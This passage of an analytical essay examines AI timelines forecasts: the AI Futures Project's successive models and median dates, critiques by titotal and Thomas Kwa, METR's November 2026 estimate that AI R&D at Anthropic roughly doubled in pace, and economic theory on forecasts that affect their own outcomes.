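The graph the team used in public did not come from the model either. It was supposed to show each doubling getting 15 percent easier, instead of 10, but the team later found a bug that made even that wrong. The team apologised, but pointed out that the graph was higher in 2025 than the model's central path. Compared with the real model, new results would have looked like stronger support for an early date.

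Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), that the team did the timelines forecast late, when moving the story's dates would have taken a great deal of work. As a result, the forecast served mainly to explain their reasoning. That is a reasonable use for a model, but a reader who saw the story beside a simulation could easily have assumed that the dates came from the simulation.

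titotal's most general objection was that many curves fit the same data. Two curves with three parameters each pass almost equally well through METR's 11 data points, yet by 2030 one has reached infinity and the other only a few months of work. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The team liked this part of the critique and agreed with it. The economists' identification problem was no different, and adding parameters does not solve it.

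### The three stages of the successor

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of December, covers timelines and takeoff in one simulation. It relates time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress slows if growth in chips or staff slows. Chips and staff are exogenous inputs, so a company in the model can't, for example, respond to a cap on chips by hiring more researchers unless the user also changes the staffing figures.

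The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is somewhat less demanding than the superhuman coder. The model extrapolates the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute such an AI needs, and projects how quickly companies will reach that amount as AI does more of the coding.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the team's term for judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and human researchers become obsolete. Its length depends on how good AI's judgment is when coding is automated, how fast that judgment improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

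Recent evidence suggests AI's judgment may lag behind its coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested AI on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks a computer can check. But when AI systems had to design new evaluations, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. A trend in coding is therefore an uncertain guide to how long the second stage will take.

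The third stage is the takeoff to superintelligence, which the team defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed a typical professional. The central question is whether AI's research judgment improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To isolate the effect of judgment, the team calculated what would happen with no further gains in compute or coding. With median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last, so judgment alone does not produce an explosion. In 38 percent of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

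Takeoff can still be fast in the full model because compute keeps growing. With Lifland's settings, the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year was 26 percent. To estimate how fast research judgment improves, the team looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This is reasonable without direct data, but research judgment may not follow the same pattern.

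### How the medians moved

The table gives the two main forecasters' medians after they adjusted the models' results. The first row is for a superhuman coder, and the others are for an automated coder.

| Version | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

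The December shift came mostly from changes to the model. The team compared the old and new models using Lifland's median settings and a superexponential curve, and the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved back about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. The old model had exaggerated this speedup, partly because of the bug and partly because it left out diminishing returns.

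Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, and so did counting experiment compute as a research input. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new time-horizon data, which showed the 80 percent horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected.

New data mattered more in the next revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that newly tested systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5, the figure he had used in April 2025. But some of this change came from METR's new task set, which shortened the measured doubling time.

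Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He was responding to new evidence, but no formula connects how impressive a system seems with the horizon a future system will need.

In August the team changed its method again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now gave most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and some weight to AI companies' revenue.

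Their simplest version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is 2 today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The model's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate it. With an uplift of 1.2 today, the automated coder arrives in May 2029, and with 4 it arrives in September 2027. That range is wide, but companies and outside researchers can narrow it by measuring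 the uplift AI already provides.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. The August forecasts, which the team revised again in November 2026, assume that only technical limits slow development.

### Thirty-three parameters against eight

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a smaller model to see how much of this machinery was necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters and Kwa's has 8. In place of time horizons, he used direct assumptions about software efficiency S and the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

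growth rate of S = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is human labour and C is compute. As in Davidson's model, each researcher counts double once AI does half the tasks. As effective compute C × S grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder, as in the earlier research equation.

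Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. With f at 99 percent, each researcher does the work of a hundred, but α is only about 0.2 in the middle of his range, so the extra labour makes research less than three times as fast. Growth in compute accounts for much of the remaining speedup. The median simulation still reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations software efficiency rises at least a thousandfold by 2035.

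Kwa's main complaint about the larger model was its sensitivity to one parameter, the ratio of each time-horizon doubling's difficulty to that of the one before. The 10 percent rule in the original model is a ratio of 0.9. Kwa found that changing this ratio could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The team's own tests in December also showed a large effect, with a switch from Kokotajlo's superexponential curve to an exponential one pushing his forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034.

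Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model is fairly robust to simplification, but his model is not an independent check because it uses the larger model's general structure and a similar path for compute. He describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses". The two models also forecast different milestones. Their rough agreement shows that a forecaster can get a date in the early 2030s without most of the larger model's detail, but both models could be wrong for the same reason.

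Economists in the 1970s had a better way to compare large models with small ones, because Cooper could score both against what the economy had done. Kwa would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible. His model is mainly about the effect of automation on AI research, and there was very little automation before 2025.

Forecasters can still score predictions about the years before full automation. The first model assumed that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 4.5 months. GPT-5 reached 26 minutes in August 2025, which implied a doubling time of about seven months since the release of the system that set the 15-minute starting point. A score at that point would have counted against the assumption, but it looked right again by early 2026, when faster progress had brought Lifland's estimate back to 4.5 months.

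The team also compares events with the predictions in *AI 2027*. In August it judged that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted, up from about 65 percent in the first quarter. Few forecasters publish anything so easy to check. But the team chooses and grades the measures itself, and the comparison can't yet test the story's account of takeoff.

The smaller model may have been most useful as criticism. Kwa had argued that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the sensitive parameter and that uplift would be a better measure. In December, Kokotajlo had already wished for good uplift data, and by August the team had made uplift its preferred measure.

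### Judgment added to the models

The team's final forecasts, which it calls "all-things-considered" views, combine a model's result with whatever the forecaster thinks the model leaves out, as economists do with add factors. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his own forecast was 2030. In December he adjusted the new model's median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

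Lifland adjusted his takeoff forecast in the other direction, toward a faster takeoff. His model gave a 43 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and he raised this to 60 percent because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the range on both sides. In August, for reasons similar to Lifland's, Halstead put a random upper limit on the length of some simulated takeoffs. He also gave each takeoff a 25 percent chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown delays.

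These corrections are easier to inspect than many add factors were, because the team publishes its reasons and the results before and after each correction. But an economist could base an add factor on an equation's recent errors and later check whether it had helped. Nobody has observed an error in the model's predicted date for an automated coder, so Lifland has to guess both the size and the cause of the error.

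He defends his habit of moving dates later on the grounds that his adjusted forecast of 2030 now looks better to him than the first model's December 2028. But he is judging his earlier forecast by a later one of his own. The 2030 forecast would be good evidence for the habit only if an automated coder had arrived at about the time he expected.

The parameters also depend on judgment. To set the ratio between successive doublings, Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave a ratio of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. He chose 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive. Hiding the implications from himself was a good precaution, but the two ratios are far apart, and the choice of ratio can move the result by two decades.

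The team defends its modelling by arguing that the alternative is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school needs some view of how soon AI will change the work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it won't be soon. The team adds that mistakes are normal in a young field, and notes that correcting some key parameters in Davidson's model moves that model's forecast from about 2040 to about 2030.

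A model can also limit what a forecaster considers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed three forecasters to the original project. They used the same second method as Lifland and Jurkovic, but their combined median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* warns that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and FutureSearch moved its final median to 2033.

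The team's history doesn't show that its models have improved on its intuitions. Lifland's median in August 2026 was almost the same as the one he had reached by judgment in April 2025. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but he deferred to the model's forecast of late 2029. Eight months later his forecast was November 2027, closer to his intuition than to the model. The intuitions may have been right, or the forecasters may have drifted back to what they already believed. Judgment can also fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts made a month earlier already seemed much too conservative.

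The best argument for publishing the models is that other people can correct them. titotal found a nine-month error by reading the code, and Kwa found the parameter that mattered most by examining the model's parts. Nobody could have done either with an unexplained hunch that coding would be automated in 2027. The chance to correct them is a good reason to build and debate such models, but a weaker reason to rely on their median dates. titotal objected above all to people basing life decisions on the models, and in December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the original forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A government that used the February 2026 version to plan for automated coding would have needed the range from 2028 to 2049 as well as the median.

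## The acceleration measured in November 2026

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts depended on how much AI speeds up software engineers, which nobody had measured well. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated something broader, the overall pace of progress at one leading company. It put that pace at about twice the March 2024 to October 2025 level and attributed most of the increase to AI.

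### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

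The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in one.

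The 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is also uncertain, because difficulty has no natural unit and whoever builds an index has to assume how it is spread across the tasks. Suppose a company's models gain 29 points by solving a group of harder questions. If those questions are only half as far above the earlier ones as the index assumes, the gain is 14.5 points and progress has not accelerated. When METR changed its assumptions about difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

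Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other developers tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

METR based its conclusion of "around twice" on the index and other evidence. The team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and METR is unsure how far it extends to other work.

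The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

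### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any such removal. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said rival companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

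Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making its models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Cooper could re-estimate other economists' models in 1972 because he had their equations and data, and titotal found a nine-month error by reading code. No outsider can check METR's 80 percent figure in these ways. Even full publication might not settle whether the figure is right, since METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

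One other figure gives some support for the pace. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that METR used the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

### Why a doubling is a large effect

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double a company's overall progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

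Effective compute grows through training compute and through better software. Suppose each normally provides half the growth. If training compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software normally provides two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

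speed of software progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

Cotra allowed for progress speeding up two to three times, which takes four to nine times the labour if experimental compute stays on its old path. She raised the labour estimate to perhaps ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra thought they matched her calculation surprisingly well.

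The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much of the new pace to attribute to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and adding 80 percent of that increase to the old rate of 1 gives 1.72.

Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the team, their model had given a probability of less than 4 percent to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that forecasters should have been less surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

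### Keeping only the runs that match

To revise its forecast, the team kept the August model and its parameter ranges, and discarded the simulations that did not match the new figure. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. The team also tried several simpler extrapolations.

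| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations matching a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgment, improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all the authors thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would also exceed top human experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027.

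The filtered result depends on a small fraction of the August simulations. Of 1,000 run with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 reach 1.7 by November. Suppose that 36 do, and that in 24 of them AI already has good research judgment and the superhuman researcher arrives in early 2027, while in the other 12 the speed-up comes from coding alone and the superhuman researcher arrives in 2029. The median is then early 2027. If the forecasters' settings had instead produced 12 of the first kind and 24 of the second, the median would be 2029. Nobody would have noticed the difference in August, because it involved only 12 simulations in 1,000. Running a million simulations would leave more that reach 1.7, but the proportions of the two kinds would still depend on parameter guesses that nobody made with such extreme cases in mind.

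Filtering on 1.7 also treats the number as known, even though METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Suppose AI's speed-up is 1.3 in 300 of the simulations and 1.7 in 36, and METR was four times as likely to report what it did if the true figure was 1.7 than if it was 1.3. Weighting the second group by four gives 144 against 300, so 1.3 still gets about two thirds of the weight. But this calculation depends on the August model being right, and someone who thinks the miss proved it wrong would have little reason to trust either count.

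Adding a second reading also changed the forecast. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The speed-up's excess over 1 then more than tripled in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7, but it had grown even faster in the typical surviving simulation.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The first possible cause they give involves coding by AI that is close to replacing a company's programmers. They also inferred that each additional point on the capability index had recently raised uplift by a larger factor than before. If so, a relation estimated from earlier points would have given too low a forecast.

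AI's research judgment in the surviving simulations is also worth checking. In the median case, it already matched that of a typical human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Kinniment and colleagues at METR that AI systems could not yet design a useful evaluation, although that study tested public models and Anthropic's internal ones may be better.

The simpler methods in the table mostly agree with one another, but several of them use data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's scores or its employees' reports exaggerate the change, the forecasts from those methods will all be too early.

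### Break, feedback loop or artefact

The higher pace could be a structural break with causes other than AI, the feedback loop arriving earlier than the models predicted, or an artefact of the tests. More than one of these could be true.

An index can accelerate even when none of its components does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total accelerated because Anthropic's share of it rose. A capability index could do the same if the tests on which AI improves fastest come to dominate it. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure,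 and a slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later pace look faster.

Still, every alternative METR tried gave some acceleration, and METR settled on a factor of about two after seeing estimates of algorithmic progress that do not depend on the public index alone. A pure artefact therefore seems the least likely of the three explanations. A single jump has also become less plausible. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time step at Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

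If the change is lasting, it resembles the location shifts that ruined many economic forecasts. AI did not necessarily cause it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance. Hiring is another possible cause of the change.

Experimental compute is a more important possible explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then noticed that METR had ruled out only training compute as an explanation. In Cotra's formula, multiplying labour by nine triples the speed of software progress, but so does tripling both labour and experimental compute. Tadepalli calculated that experimental compute at twice its trend level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

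He also doubted the uplift that the feedback explanation needs. He used a model of Greenblatt's in which

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

In this model, making every researcher seven times as fast multiplies the speed of progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91 percent of experimental compute would cancel that gain. A company with such an uplift should therefore rather lose 90 percent of its experimental compute than its AI, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the latest AI. In the same model, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

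The OpenAI survey probably understates the total effect, because it compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from AI than Anthropic's do. But people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked to choose a multiple, so the survey is good evidence against twelvefold uplift.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses this argument to bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. The conclusion partly depends on what counts as a cause. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did this, AI caused the extra compute as well as the higher productivity. Separating the two effects matters little for an unconditional forecast as long as the company can keep buying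 chips. It matters a great deal to a government considering a cap on research compute, because a cap would stop the part of the acceleration that works through experiments. METR's single figure for AI's share doesn't show how large that part is.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI's help with research were decisive, the company with the best internal models should pull further ahead. Instead, Google DeepMind's public models caught up with much of the field during 2026, although the company's research automation results looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. He admits that a gap in unreleased models probably remains.

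### Data that would separate the explanations

Past scores can hardly distinguish a break from a feedback loop. Suppose that with a break, AECI's growth rate jumped to 29 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there, while with a feedback loop, it rose steadily from 20 to 38 over the following twelve months. AECI would gain 29 points by October 2026 in both cases, and the two paths would differ by only about two points halfway through. If each pattern continued, the feedback loop would put AECI about 7 points higher than the break by April 2027 and 18 points higher by October 2027.

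Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* sets out several curves to compare, including a straight line, a line with one break and an exponential. It uses a criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose between the straight line and the broken one, since a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well. An analyst should date each model from when employees began using it, which METR could do but outsiders usually can't. A model can speed up research inside a company for months before it is released and appears in public data.

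Even a rising growth rate would not prove that AI was the cause, because a company could also be adding compute faster and faster. The table therefore pairs each explanation with a test inside the company.

| Explanation | AECI over the next year | Evidence inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting break with other causes | Rises by about 29 points | Teams given last year's AI do almost as well as the rest |
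| Feedback loop | Rises by well over 29 points | Teams given last year's AI fall far behind |
| Artefact of the tests | Depends on which tests it includes | The compute needed for a fixed result falls no faster than before |

To compare teams, the company would have to choose at random which ones get the better AI and give them all equal compute. Otherwise it might give the best AI to its best researchers, or more experiments to the teams with better AI. The third test needs estimates of algorithmic progress, which METR saw and Anthropic removed. Outsiders could make a rougher version by testing old and new models on a fixed set of tasks that no developer had seen.

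### Most forecasters were too slow

The surprise in November followed many smaller ones. Two weeks before METR's assessment, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

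Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of that level was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

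Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then, and they were right. Having underestimated how fast test scores would rise is therefore not a reason to make every AI forecast earlier.

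Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older one. Economists face the same problem when they suspect a location shift, and Todd's compromise was reasonable with the data he had. He also misjudged how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20, because both double the number of problems solved. A forecaster who sees the first step and adds two points to a score of 10 percent will predict 12 percent instead of 20.

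These misses are not fully independent, since a single faster trend could produce errors on mathematics, coding and revenue together. They still make it harder to believe that the November miss was purely accidental. If forecasts had been too high as often as too low, a result in the top 4 percent of one distribution might have been bad luck.

Forecasters who have predicted too little progress can go on to predict too much, as the Fed's staff did with inflation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of as one possibility. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

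Tadepalli objects more strongly to the step after that, from an automated researcher to AI that exceeds experts in every field. METR measured progress in AI research, and he thinks its results are no evidence of how quickly this step would happen. People who expect it to be slow usually argue that AI companies would need new data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. The November forecasts assume the step is another research milestone, so a reader who rejects that assumption could accept all of METR's figures and still expect superintelligence much later.

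## How investors, companies and governments respond to AI forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development, but they hoped somebody would. They wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the leading companies' work. If the companies took this advice, the AI researcher would probably not arrive in 2027. Economists were arguing about forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict before anyone had built a large macroeconomic model.

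### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts of the economy are bound to fail. People who believe a forecast change their plans, which changes the outcome. The forecaster can publish a corrected version that allows for this, but people will react to each new correction too, without end. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can leave his train at Canterbury or stay on it to Dover. If a forecaster announces which station Holmes will choose, Moriarty will go there and Holmes will choose the other one.

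Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market in which suppliers see a price forecast before the price is settled. Herbert Simon considered an election in which voters see a poll. All three looked for a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after people have reacted to it. Modigliani later helped build the Fed-MIT-Penn model.

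The proof is short for a forecast of a single number. Suppose a milestone must arrive between 0 and 30 years from now. If the forecaster publishes 0, the true figure can't be lower, and if she publishes 30, it can't be higher. So as the published figure rises from 0 to 30, the true figure starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If the true figure changes without jumps, the two must be equal somewhere. The proof doesn't apply to Holmes because he has only two stations to choose from, so his response has to jump.

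The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know how everyone reacts, including how much they believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A forecaster of AI would have to know how investors and governments respond to her forecast, which takeoff models mostly leave out.

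The Lucas critique also concerns expectations, but it applies when policy changes, whether or not anyone has published a forecast. If a government caps the chips that companies may use for research, a modeller's old parameters may be wrong even if she has never shown her forecast to anyone. A self-affecting forecast can change the outcome without a change of policy, but only if people read it, as when a fund manager reads that takeoff is near and buys shares in a chipmaker. Both problems arise if a forecast persuades a government to impose a cap.

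### Alarm and excitement

Let P be the number of years to some milestone that a forecaster publishes, and T the number it actually takes. Suppose people expect the milestone in ten years until they hear from her, although it would really take three. A shorter forecast alarms governments, and each year by which it falls short of ten leads them to cause half a year of delay:

T = 3 + 0.5 × (10 − P)

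If a forecaster publishes a forecast of 3 years, which would have been right if nobody had read it, government alarm delays the milestone and it takes 6.5 years. If she publishes 6.5 years, governments are less alarmed and it takes 4.75 years. The forecast is self-consistent at about 5.3 years, where the published time (P) equals the actual time (T).

Now suppose that the milestone would take six years at the current level of investment, and that a shorter forecast excites investors instead. Each year by which it falls short of ten draws in enough money to bring the milestone forward by half a year:

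T = 6 − 0.5 × (10 − P)

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of six years, the milestone takes four. The self-consistent forecast is two years, because the milestone would take two years if she published that number, even though it would have taken six if she had published nothing.

The table shows what happens if she keeps publishing the date implied by the response to her previous forecast, with little time between revisions. In the last column, alarm is three times as strong, and each year of shortfall causes a 1.5-year delay.

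| Forecast | Alarm | Excitement | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 6.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4.75 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Fourth | 5.6 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 2.25 | 6.2 |
| Self-consistent | 5.3 | 2 | 7.2 |

When alarm is strong, the forecaster starts close to the right answer and moves away from it, because each error is 1.5 times as large as the last. She could still reach 7.2 by moving only halfway to each new estimate, which would take her from 7 to 7.25 and then to 7.19.

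If a forecast excites investors and their money speeds up AI progress, the forecaster has to shorten her timeline at every revision, so she appears to have underestimated progress each time. Most AI forecasters have underestimated progress, but they would have the same record if the technology had advanced faster than they expected for other reasons. Repeated underestimates are therefore not enough to show that forecasts are driving investment.

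If excitement is three times as strong, and nobody can reach the milestone in less than a year, then forecasts of 1 and 18 years are both self-consistent. A forecaster who publishes 17 will see the date fall to 16.5, then 15.75, and eventually to 1. If she publishes 19, the date moves to 19.5 and keeps receding as investors lose interest, even though the technology is the same in both cases. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even if her private one is wrong.

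Computer scientists study the same problem as "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses programs whose predictions change the data later used to retrain them. For example, a bank might charge a borrower a higher interest rate because its program rates them as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls a program stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions, relative to how sharply the penalty for errors rises. If the penalty is the squared error in years, changing P by one year must move T by less than one year. The first two columns of the table meet that condition, and the last does not.

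Different groups can also respond at different speeds, as Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) show in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*. Investors can react to an AI forecast within weeks, while a law may take years. Suppose a forecast that a milestone is six years away attracts investment that cuts the time to four. The forecast also alarms a government, which starts work on a law that would add two years of delay and cancel the effect of the investment. If the law takes five years to pass, the milestone arrives a year before the law does.

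The accuracy of a published forecast can be misleading too. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose the chance that a company automates its coding by 2028 is 10 percent plus 0.8 times whatever probability a forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50 percent is self-consistent, because publishing it makes the chance 50 percent. If she publishes 100 percent, the chance rises to 90 percent and she will probably look right. Her average squared error is then 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the self-consistent forecast.

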